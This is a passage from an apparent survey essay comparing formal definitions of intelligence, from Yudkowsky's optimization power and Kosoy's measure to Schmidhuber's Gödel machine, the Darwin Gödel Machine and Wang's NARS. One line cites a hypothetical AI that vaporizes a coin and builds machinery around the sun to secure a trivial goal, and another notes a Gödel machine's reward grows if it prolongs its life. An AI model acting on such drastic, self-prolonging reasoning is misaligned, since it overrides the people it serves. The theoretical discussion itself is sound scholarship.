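Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, combines the parts into the phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization". He builds this definition in three steps, in words and without a formula. The paper is about whether a machine that improves its own thinking would get enough in return to keep going. Yudkowsky warns that the definition may be wrong for the paper's purposes, because the historical record seldom shows how narrow a target anyone hit. For those purposes, he thinks it may be better to point at whatever comes out of brains and can play chess, price bonds and work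 out gravity.

So Yudkowsky formally defines only optimization power. His efficiency condition divides optimization power by the resources used, but gives no unit for measuring resources. His breadth condition doesn't list the domains or say how to weight them. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, fully covers breadth but deliberately leaves out resources.

### Hanson and the trouble with dividing

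Hanson objected that dividing by "resources" makes little sense. He suggested using a production function, a tool from economics that would relate a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. A researcher can then ask how much output rises when memory increases and everything else stays fixed. Intelligence would be one of the features that raise output, much as IQ is in studies of human performance. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group unlike tasks and inputs, and to decide which features count as intelligence.

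In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that his division of bits by resources was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second may be much better designed, because bits are logarithmic. A program that guesses at random and keeps its best guess gets roughly 10 bits from a thousand guesses and roughly 20 from a million. Its bits per guess fall by a factor of about 500 even though the program is the same, so Hanson was right to object to the ratio.

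Yudkowsky did not accept the replacement. A production function works best with interchangeable inputs and outputs, such as tonnes of steel, whereas a second copy of an essay adds almost nothing to the first. Economists get around this with market prices, but those depend on the judgment of people and firms, so a society with foolish investors will misprice things. Prices taken from an economy also can't show how intelligent that economy is. A mind that trades two units of processing for one of memory might be valuing them correctly, or it might be bad at using processors. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs of minds have no ranking.

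A later proposal puts the cost inside the logarithm. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, define search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the cost of reaching a solution by random walk and the organism's own cost. A random searcher scores zero however many resources it uses, which removes the defect in Yudkowsky's ratio. They applied the measure to models of amoebas following chemical trails and of flatworms regrowing their heads in a barium solution. The organisms were between two hundred and a sextillion times as efficient as random search, or about 2.3 to 21 on the scale. Each figure covers one chosen problem, so it doesn't measure breadth.

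### Easy targets and exhaustive search

Legg commented on the September post, objecting that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a small space can be practically impossible to find if there are no clues to its location. He concluded that a very simple program on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

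A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two programs that each have to output ten million bits. In the first program's output, no two neighbouring bits can be equal. The second program's output has to make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings alternate perfectly, so the first program scores 9,999,999 bits if it prints one of them. Far more strings are pleasant songs, so the second program scores lower, even though the first is easy to write in a line or two.

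Yudkowsky replies that how hard a problem feels is different from how much optimization a solution contains. The alternating string seems easy because a person immediately sees the short program that produces it. It would be the harder of the two for a searcher that could only submit whole strings and get "yes" or "no" back. A mind far above the human level might find Deep Blue as easy to write as the alternating program, but Deep Blue would still beat Kasparov.

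This is a fair defence of optimization power as a measure of results, but Yudkowsky had introduced it to quantify the power of a mind. If the alternating program has millions of bits of optimization power and hardly any intelligence, then the definition of intelligence depends almost entirely on the conditions of efficiency and breadth, which have no formula.

Tim Tyler, another commenter, argued that if nobody counts time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. A good answer appears in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a question posted by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The formula scores the outcome that a system actually reaches, so a program that is still searching when its time runs out is scored as having achieved nothing. But the same program then gets one score after ten minutes and another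 after ten years, so the score can only apply to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and not to an algorithm by itself.

### Armstrong's problems

Armstrong published a longer list of difficulties later in 2012. He was willing to accept that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, since the measure is of actual power. He was less comfortable that a system whose goal is to write a brilliant sonnet scores higher than an identical system whose goal is to write it in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second may be more dangerous. The commenters had also found that an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads can never score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to make sure.

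The score also depends on how many worse outcomes are included in the list of possible outcomes. Armstrong imagines an agent whose goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle numbers of up to ten digits and about 66 bits if it can handle twenty, even though the agent does the same easy thing in both cases.

His most technical problem is how to score gambles. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, achieving utility 7 is worth 3 bits, 6 is worth 2 bits and 4 is worth 1 bit. A coin toss between 7 and 4 would average 2 bits, the same as a certain 6. If the top utility rises from 7 to ten trillion, the bits stay the same because the ranks do, but the gamble becomes vastly better than the certain 6, so no rule for averaging the bits can be right in both cases.

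Yudkowsky deals with uncertain results by ranking plans by expected utility, which handles this gamble but makes the score depend on which plans are on the list. If the list includes every possible gamble over the eight outcomes, weighted evenly, a plan that guarantees the best outcome has zero share of the total weight and so scores infinitely many bits.

Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed that bits add up across separate tasks. A machine that solves an eight-state puzzle perfectly exerts 3 bits of optimization, and solving it again brings the total to 6, though the machine is no more powerful. The commenter proposed keeping the original formula for the optimization exerted on one occasion and defining the machine's power as the average over the results it would tend to get. One unusually bad result, which may be due to luck, would then no longer determine the machine's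 score.

### Compared with what?

The measure over outcomes is meant to represent what would happen without optimization, which is easy to specify in a simple case. Suppose a room would have one chance in 2,048 of being tidy if nobody switched on the cleaning robot. With the robot on, the room ends up tidy, so the robot has shown 11 bits of optimization. If a cleaner was coming anyway and the chance was already one half, the robot has shown 1 bit. Learning more about how well the robot works changes neither figure, because both depend on the room's chance of being tidy without it.

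A baseline is harder to define when the observer's beliefs about the world already include the agent. For example, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through a strange city can't predict each turn, but expects to arrive. If the visitor uses everything they believe to imagine possible journeys, they all end at the airport, and the friend's success looks unremarkable. To get a useful baseline, the visitor has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering the streets, the car and the traffic. This requires separating the friend's purpose from the rest of the world. A general procedure for doing so would already contain a way of detecting agents, so the measure cannot be used to detect them.

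Armstrong made the related point that a complete description of the final state of the world includes whether the agent exists in it. To call a world with the agent "the same" as one without it, someone has to decide which differences to ignore, and a powerful agent may have changed nearly everything.

A controlled experiment with two identical rooms, only one of which contains the robot, avoids most of this problem. This method works for robots and chess programs, but nobody can rerun human history without the engineers. Alex Flint later defined optimizing systems without this baseline, by whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance.

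### Wealth and power

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which likewise let people achieve unlikely goals. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised the same objection in May 2026, arguing that if intelligence is the ability to get what one wants, billionaires and heads of government must be the most intelligent people alive.

Yudkowsky never equated optimization power with intelligence, which he would measure by dividing that power by the resources used, including any fortune. This answer depends on counting the resources correctly, and a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* shows how easily an asset can be missed. In the comment's example, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then do far more than Einstein, solely because he knows the password.

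Averaging over many environments deals with the objection better. Each environment sets its own starting position and only the policy carries over, so a measure like Legg and Hutter's gives no credit for money an agent has in one of them. The password does carry over, as part of the policy, but it hardly affects the score, because an environment in which a random 40-bit password opens an account takes about 40 extra bits to specify, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a trillion. Skill at making money or winning allies can help in many environments, so the average rightly gives credit for it. A contributor to the 2012 discussion mentioned a similar idea, that optimization power might be the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a standard set of environments, but added that this was a long way from a formalization.

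Once averaged, the score no longer measures what an agent can do in the world it is actually in. Yudkowsky's main concern is whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, and the unaveraged quantity is the relevant one for that question. This is because an AI that has acquired money and allies is more dangerous than an equally clever one without them.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

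Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, repaired the measure in a different way. Instead of ranking outcomes in the world, she ranks policies, and instead of counting every policy equally she gives more weight to those that a short program can produce. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by ζ and U, satisfies

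K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

K is Kolmogorov complexity, as before. ζ₀ is the universal prior, which weights environments by simplicity, much as AIXI does. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the agent's assumed beliefs are from the universal prior, and is zero if they are the same. Under the inequality, any program that matches the agent's success must be at least g bits longer than D plus the number of bits needed to state the goal. If D is 50 bits, the goal takes 100 bits to state, and the shortest program that does as well is 1,150 bits long, then g is 1,000.

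The length of the shortest program that matches an agent is closely related to Yudkowsky's optimization power. A program made of random bits has about a 2^(−n) chance of being one particular n-bit program. So if the shortest program that matches the agent has n bits, a random program will match the agent with a probability of about 2^(−n). When policies are the outcomes, the agent's optimization power is therefore roughly n bits.

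This version answers Legg's objection about easy targets. The alternating string still has 9,999,999 bits of optimization power if all strings count equally, but a very short program prints it, so its g is close to zero. A longer string would barely raise g. This version also prevents anyone from raising g by inventing a goal to fit the behaviour. If U rewards doing whatever π does, then U is about as complex as π, and g is again close to zero. Kosoy adds that changing the reference machine shifts g by at most a fixed number of bits, whereas it can change Legg and Hutter's ranking drastically.

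She also gave a version that counts computation, replacing K with a weighted sum of program length, memory use and the logarithm of running time. This version still doesn't measure the efficiency Yudkowsky wanted, because the score depends on the lowest such sum among programs that could match the agent, rather than on the resources the agent itself uses. Two programs with identical behaviour therefore get the same g, even if one uses a thousand times as much computing time.

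Kosoy and Appel returned to Yudkowsky's original form in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), a theory of agents that are part of the physical universe:

g(G) = −log Pr [ L(π) ≤ L(G*) ], with π drawn at random from ξ

G is the agent's program, and G* is the policy it carries out. L is the expected loss, where lower is better, and ξ is a baseline mixture of policies; the suggested mixture favours simplicity. If a policy drawn at random from ξ has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as G*, the agent scores 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The definition also avoids using a world without the agent as the baseline, because the agent's program stays in place and only the policy varies. However, it needs a good deal of machinery to work out which computations a physical universe is running.

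Optimization power requires that the agent's actions affect what happens next, but the environment can otherwise be as closed as a row of switches. Requiring success across domains means that the agent must handle unfamiliar situations, but doesn't specify which ones. An irreversible mistake counts only to the extent that it makes the outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel's version goes further than Yudkowsky's by placing the agent inside its environment.

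## Schmidhuber: provable self-improvement, curiosity and limited computing time

Yudkowsky wanted intelligence to include efficiency but had no unit for measuring the resources an agent uses. Schmidhuber's main design needs no separate unit for computing time, because a machine that computes for longer has less time left to earn reward.

Schmidhuber gave no single formula for intelligence. He comes closest to a definition in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), where he says that an ideal agent should use its limited hardware in the best and most efficient way. He offers the Gödel machine as the exact version of that statement. Like Hutter's AIXI, it is an ideal rather than a scale. A test based on games, which he proposed with Tom Schaul and Julian Togelius, does provide a score. His work on curiosity concerns what a system should learn when nobody is rewarding it.

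### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with a single life of T time steps, where T may be unknown. It starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment and can be any learning method, however poor. The other searches for proofs that a change to the machine's software would be worth making. The machine can replace either program.

A utility function determines what is worth making. The typical one is

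u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's internal state, including its software, Env is the state of the environment, and r is the reward at each step. μ is the environment's probability distribution, which may be unknown to the machine, and E_μ is the average over possible outcomes under that distribution. Utility is therefore the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. Actions that prolong its life can raise this total. A designer can choose another goal, such as maximizing the worst-case reward, if it can be described formally.

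To prove anything about utility, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

| Subject of the axioms | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's state | The instruction counter goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what computations and actions cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11 |
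| Environment | Which probability rules the environment may follow | Any computable rule |
| Uncertainty | Ordinary mathematics, including probability theory | How to calculate an expected value |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula above |

The software can include a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text.

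The proof searcher tries programs that write proofs, because a short program can produce a long proof. In phase i, each program w runs for 2^i × P(w) steps, where P(w) is a probability assigned to it in advance. A program with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. These programs can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording what the machine's memory contains at a stated time. The last option lets the machine reason from what it has observed.

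The searcher also proposes code that would change the machine's software. The machine runs this code only if it has proved, for some time t₁ that is still ahead, that

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The switchbit is one bit of memory that starts at 0. The machine runs the new code if the bit is set to 1 and continues searching if it stays at 0. Once the machine has a proof, a routine checks that there is enough time before t₁, sets the bit, waits for t₁ to pass and hands control to the new code.

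Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem says that, if the axioms are consistent, running the new code has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce something else. This addresses the concern that a machine that takes the first improvement it finds might miss a much larger one, because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of better rewrites that further searching might find. The theorem also covers later self-changes, because utility includes all the reward the machine will earn after them.

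"Globally optimal" here means that switching to the new software is better than letting the current searcher continue, not that the new software is the best the hardware could run. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore some improvements because no proof of their usefulness exists, and others because it cannot find the proof in time. In some environments it never proves anything useful and keeps its original software. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, but people often adopt improvements that they can't prove to be useful.

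### Computing time as a cost

AIXI has unlimited computing power between one perception and the next, whereas time passes while a Gödel machine computes. The Gödel machine's axioms can also specify a penalty for each instruction it executes.

Suppose a machine receives a reward of 0.5 per step. Rewriting itself would take 10,000 steps, during which it would receive nothing, and would then raise its reward to 0.6 per step. With a million steps left, it would receive a total of 990,000 × 0.6 = 594,000 if it rewrote itself, compared with 500,000 otherwise. With 50,000 steps left, it would receive 24,000 compared with 25,000, so it should not rewrite itself. The rewrite increases its total reward only if more than 60,000 steps remain.

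Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. It examines all proofs up to some length before it takes any action, and each action can then take about t × 2^l steps. If l is only 100 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors like this when they compare algorithms, but they matter if the utility function counts time. Schmidhuber imagines starting a Gödel machine with Hutter's program in a world that rewards repeatedly pressing a lever. A short proof could show that the machine should abandon its preparations and start pressing, and it might even delete its proof searcher.

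### The Speed Prior

The environment axioms can also include assumptions about which environments are likely. AIXI's weight for an environment depends on the length of the program that computes it, regardless of how long that program takes to run. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines an alternative, the Speed Prior, under which the total probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute is inversely proportional to t.

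The definition imagines running all programs in phases, each about twice as long as the one before. In phase i, a program of ℓ bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. The probability of a string x is

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Sᵢ(x)

where Sᵢ(x) adds up 2^(−ℓ) for every program whose output begins with x in phase i. A program that needs t steps first succeeds in phase ℓ + log₂ t. Adding up its contributions from that phase onwards gives 2 × 2^(−2ℓ) / t, so ten times the running time means a tenth of the weight.

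If weight depends on length alone, a 20-bit program that takes 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) has 32 times the weight of a 25-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand). Under the Speed Prior, the 25-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of the 20-bit one. A world with short laws that take an immense amount of computation to simulate is therefore simple for AIXI but very unlikely under the Speed Prior.

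*The New AI* presents this as replacing the shortest description of an object with the fastest, and gives a computable method for making nearly optimal predictions. But in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that no program can compute Schmidhuber's prior in polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computation. They also showed that the prior successfully predicts deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time, but left open how well it predicts random ones.

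Schmidhuber suggests the Speed Prior as an axiom for a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. The robot dies if it runs out of petrol or falls off a cliff, and its reward is proportional to how long it lives.

### Curiosity as bits saved

When rewards from outside are rare, an agent may have little to guide its learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, adds an internal reward for finding regularities:

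curiosity reward = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

Here h is the agent's whole history of perceptions and actions, and C is the number of bits needed to encode it with a given model. Both models have to encode the same history, because otherwise the change in bits would partly reflect the new data.

Suppose an agent watches 10,000 black or white flashes in one of several situations:

| What the agent watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Curiosity reward |
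|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Random flashes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| A repeating pattern it has just worked out | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 |
| The same pattern, already familiar | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The dark room becomes boring once the agent has learned to predict it, and random flashes are boring because they have no pattern to learn. An agent rewarded for being surprised would watch the flashes forever. The digits of π also look random to simple statistical methods, but an agent that could discover a short program for them would earn a large reward. In one version, C also includes the logarithm of the model's running time, so halving that time is worth as much as saving one bit.

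Schmidhuber wants to build curiosity into agents. He acknowledges that a universal agent would discover for itself when curiosity is useful, but thinks this could take an enormous amount of computation. He assumes that understanding the past helps an agent achieve future goals, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". His assumption is a large one in an environment with traps, where an agent may learn something only by making a fatal mistake.

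### PowerPlay

The curious agent looks for learnable patterns in its experience. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that invents its own tasks. At each stage, the system looks for a new task and a modified version of its problem solver. It accepts the pair only if it can demonstrate that the old solver fails at the new task, and that the modified solver succeeds at it and can still do every task learned earlier. It then starts again with the modified solver.

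The search favours pairs with short descriptions that take little time to find and check, so "simplest" covers the effort of inventing the task, solving it and checking that the solver has lost no earlier abilities. At first, the task may be just to copy an input to the output, but once the solver can copy anything, the system has to find a different task. A new task can also be to do an earlier one faster or with less memory. To save time, the system can record which parts of the solver each task uses, and retest only the tasks that a change might affect.

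Unlike the Gödel machine, PowerPlay doesn't have to prove things about the rest of its lifetime, but it is greedy, so it may learn many easy skills before a hard one that would be more useful. Schmidhuber also accepts that the tasks it invents may not help with tasks set by people, and may even slow the system down.

Checking old skills is difficult in a changing world, because the world, rather than the solver, may have caused a failure. In the strict version of the check, the system replays its recorded inputs and confirms that the new solver produces the same actions as before. Reaching the same goal in changed surroundings counts as a different task. This check preserves an old sequence of actions even if it no longer works. In a looser version, the system retries the task in the real environment, which requires assuming that a limited number of trials is representative.

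### Measuring intelligence through games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, turn Legg and Hutter's measure into something a tester could run. They limit the environments to games that always end and have a bounded score. In place of Kolmogorov complexity, they use

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l is the length of the game's description, which need not be the shortest possible, and τ is the expected time needed to compute one game. A tester draws games at random with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K) and averages the agent's results. The tester can stop at any time, and the estimate becomes more accurate with more games.

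The agent has a fixed amount of time for each game and decides when to stop learning and start the evaluation, after which it cannot switch back. Normally, only games completed after the switch count, so an agent can explore without lowering its score. Schaul and colleagues reject dividing reward by the resources used, because an agent could then score well by acting randomly at great speed.

The scores depend on the language the testers use to describe the games. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in one language and six lines in another that specialises in board games. Since every extra bit halves a game's weight, the choice of language largely determines what the test measures. Random descriptions also produce many trivial or impossible games, but these barely affect the ranking because competent agents all get the same scores on them.

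Resetting the game before the evaluation also means that irreversible mistakes made during learning don't lower the score. An agent that walks off a cliff fifty times before learning to avoid it can score as high as one that was careful from the start. This is reasonable for comparing how well agents learn, but it makes the test a poor guide to how they would do in a world where they can't start over.

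### Proofs about the real world

A proof that a rewrite is useful depends on axioms about the machine's environment. Schmidhuber argues that formal proof still makes sense in an uncertain world, because the axioms can include probability theory and researchers regularly prove theorems about learning in random environments. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of making the rewrite or of continuing without it, only to prove which is higher. In his example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent could prove that it should leave now and work out the details of its route later.

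This reply shows that useful proofs are possible, but not that anyone can supply true axioms. If the shop has closed early for a holiday, an agent whose axioms give the closing time as 8.30 can still prove that it should go, and will find the shop closed. The optimality theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. An axiom that the shop is probably open helps only if the probability is about right.

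A cautious designer could assume only that the environment follows some computable rule. This reduces the risk of false axioms but makes useful theorems harder to prove, because almost any rewrite will do harm in some computable environment. Weighting the environments, for instance with the Speed Prior, gives a meaningful way to judge a rewrite overall, but the proof must then cover an average over all of them. Better theorem provers would help with this calculation but could not establish whether the weights suited the real world. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this dependence on outside assumptions, since it has to add the axioms and the utility function from outside to align another self-improvement design with the Gödel machine.

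Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, conclude that it is impossible in practice to prove the benefit of changes such as adding tools to a programming agent built on a large language model, and propose testing the changes instead. Extra tools seem likely to help, but whether they do depends on how the model was trained and on the task. For example, a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

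### Replacing proof with testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one programming agent, which consists of a fixed language model and code that provides the model's instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite this code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

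Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects, and the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included editing parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts before choosing the best. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to other language models:

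| Language model on SWE-bench | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), used during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

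Those dips suggest an agent's current score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found such a mismatch in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). Their system judges an agent by the pooled results of its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested.

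In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base changes on comparisons, either between one agent's attempts at two tasks or between two agents' attempts at the same task. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, their system's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. For a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 per cent for the Mendel Gödel Machine. The systems used different language models, so we can't tell from these scores which method of self-improvement is better.

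Other successors change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), evolves a reviewer alongside the programming agent. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. This matters outside programming, because getting better at poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. Their system also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They note that the tasks and language models stayed fixed, and that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

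Testing removes the need for axioms about the world and can reveal benefits that nobody could have derived, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof provides. A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, whereas a Gödel machine's theorem covers all the reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. With 60 randomly chosen tasks, an agent that can solve half of all such tasks will usually score between 37 and 63 per cent, so a small gain may be luck. Passing a test also doesn't show that switching to a new design is better than continuing to search. The archive reduces the risk of getting stuck with a mediocre design but doesn't eliminate it. Computing time isn't counted in the score either, although one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

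Testing also requires that failures be survivable. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, so a bad version could do little damage. Schmidhuber pointed out in 2003 that an agent with one life cannot test lifelong strategies this way, because trying the first would use up its life. A proof could compare the strategies in advance, if its axioms were true.

The Gödel machine doesn't require an open environment, since in one of Schmidhuber's examples it only has to find a short route through a network. But its framework allows for lasting effects, unfamiliar situations and fatal mistakes. It also comes closer than AIXI to placing the agent inside its environment, because the machine reasons about its own hardware and software. Curiosity and PowerPlay require novelty, but neither gives an agent a reason to avoid irreversible mistakes.

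## Wang, Xu and Goertzel: adapting with limited knowledge and resources

A Gödel machine weighs computing time against reward. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, instead makes the shortage of time part of his definition of intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

Wang arrives at this by contrasting intelligence with ordinary computing. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer states it as a rule that pairs each input with the right output, finds an algorithm that follows the rule, and runs it. This fails if nobody can state the problem that way, nobody has an algorithm, or the algorithm would take too long. Wang observes that people face problems of all these kinds and still live reasonably well without solving them perfectly, and he takes that ability to be intelligence.

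### What "insufficient" requires

Wang defines the shortage of knowledge and resources by three conditions. One is that the system must be finite, with roughly constant processing speed and memory. Every physical machine meets this condition, but Wang also expects the system to manage its resources instead of just using them.

It must also work in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, even while the system is busy. Each has a deadline or at least some urgency, so a correct answer may be useless if it comes too late.

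Finally, the system must be open to tasks of any content, as long as they come in a form it can process. A program that reads only English may ignore a request in Chinese, but it must respond reasonably to any request in English, even one that conflicts with its beliefs or requires skills it lacks.

"Insufficient" is therefore stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited resources, but they are sufficient because it accepts only arithmetic. Wang makes the same point about "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's account of how people choose without considering everything. A system can satisfy Simon's idea by rejecting every task it can't already do, which Wang's conditions rule out.

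Under these conditions, no answer is guaranteed to be right or the best available, because the future may differ from the past and a system short of time has to skip possibilities it has identified as relevant. Wang's design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), combines small steps of inference as it goes instead of following a fixed procedure for each type of problem. It divides its time among many tasks according to priorities that depend on its experience. It may handle the same question differently the second time, because its memory and workload have changed.

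### Adapting without succeeding

By "adaptation" Wang means changes that a single system makes during its life in response to its own experience. He judges them by that experience, not by their results, so a system that revises its behaviour sensibly has adapted even if the world then changes and the revision makes things worse. Legg and Hutter reach a similar verdict on the player who says yes to the thirteenth $10 note and gets shot. Under their formula, however, such learning raises a system's score only because it earns more reward on average across environments, whereas Wang's definition doesn't refer to an average.

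According to Wang, intelligence has an advantage when the environment changes, but not too quickly or radically. In a static environment, a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, nothing works.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on the definition in 2020. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argued that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role. Their argument has some merit, since a system could keep revising its beliefs in response to experience without getting better at anything.

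Kristinn Thórisson, of Reykjavik University, was more enthusiastic. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he called this definition the most important yet proposed, because it concerns how an agent handles novelty by itself. Even an hour's walk through a city involves more combinations of circumstances than anyone could work out beforehand and store in a table, which is a practical answer to Block's imaginary machine that looks up all its replies.

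Thórisson thought "adaptation" was too loose a word, because sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by evolution. He proposed adding "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or somebody else can put arbitrary conditions on how the agent adapts, which nobody can do with evolution. For example, an intelligent agent can wash the dishes without breaking them, or wash them before noon, if someone asks.

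Peter Stone, in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), accepted the definition as one among many but complained that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand its few words. Wang judges definitions by Carnap's four standards, one of which is exactness, so the definition fails one of his own standards. The three conditions make the meaning clearer, but they don't draw a sharp line. Wang allows that a system will have enough knowledge and time for some easy tasks, and he applies the conditions to its situation as a whole. He gives no rule for how many easy tasks a system can have before it no longer meets the conditions.

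### Why AIXI would not qualify

AIXI does lack knowledge, since it has to learn about its environment from scratch. But it has unlimited computing power between perceptions, so it fails the conditions of being finite and working in real time. Wang stops short of saying that AIXI is not intelligent, and he calls Legg and Hutter's definition different from his rather than wrong. He does remark that AIXI basically checks every possibility and picks the best, which people don't usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

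Legg and Hutter had rejected limits on resources as "superfluous, or wrong". Wang replies that, as far as he knows, every test of intelligence has a time limit, stated or implied. He partly concedes that the finiteness condition is superfluous for actual machines, and says he aims it mainly at theoretical models, most of which ignore resources.

Legg and Hutter's example of the small-brained rat is a good argument against dividing ability by resources, but Wang's definition doesn't do that. Their other case, a vastly more powerful kind of computer, is harder for him to answer. If some new physics let engineers build AIXI, Legg and Hutter would call it as intelligent as anything could be, while Wang would have to call it computation, however well it did at everything. I don't see a neutral way to decide that case, because the answer depends on whether "intelligence" refers to results, as Legg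 and Hutter use it, or to a way of coping with limited knowledge and resources, as Wang does.

Wang also objects that an agent facing a fixed probability rule can change only its rewards and never its environment. This is too strong, because the rule that connects actions to consequences may describe a world that the agent changes, even though the agent can't change the rule itself. On the playground slide, for example, climbing changes where the agent is and therefore what can happen next.

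### Scoring the rate of learning

Wang's definition doesn't produce a number, which is a drawback for comparing machines. Chen, who adopts Carnap's standards from Wang, complains that most definitions of intelligence are impractical to test. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that comparison is more basic than measurement. We can often tell that one system is more intelligent than another without a unit of intelligence, and some pairs may have no ranking.

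He also argues that testers should look at how fast a score rises rather than how high it is. Let S(t) be a system's score on some set of problems at time t, and S′(t) the score's rate of change.

| Type of system | Score, S(t) | Rate of change, S′(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computation | Constant | Zero |
| Machine learning as usually practised | Rises, then levels off | Positive, then falls towards zero |
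| Adaptation, as in NARS | Keeps rising | Roughly constant |

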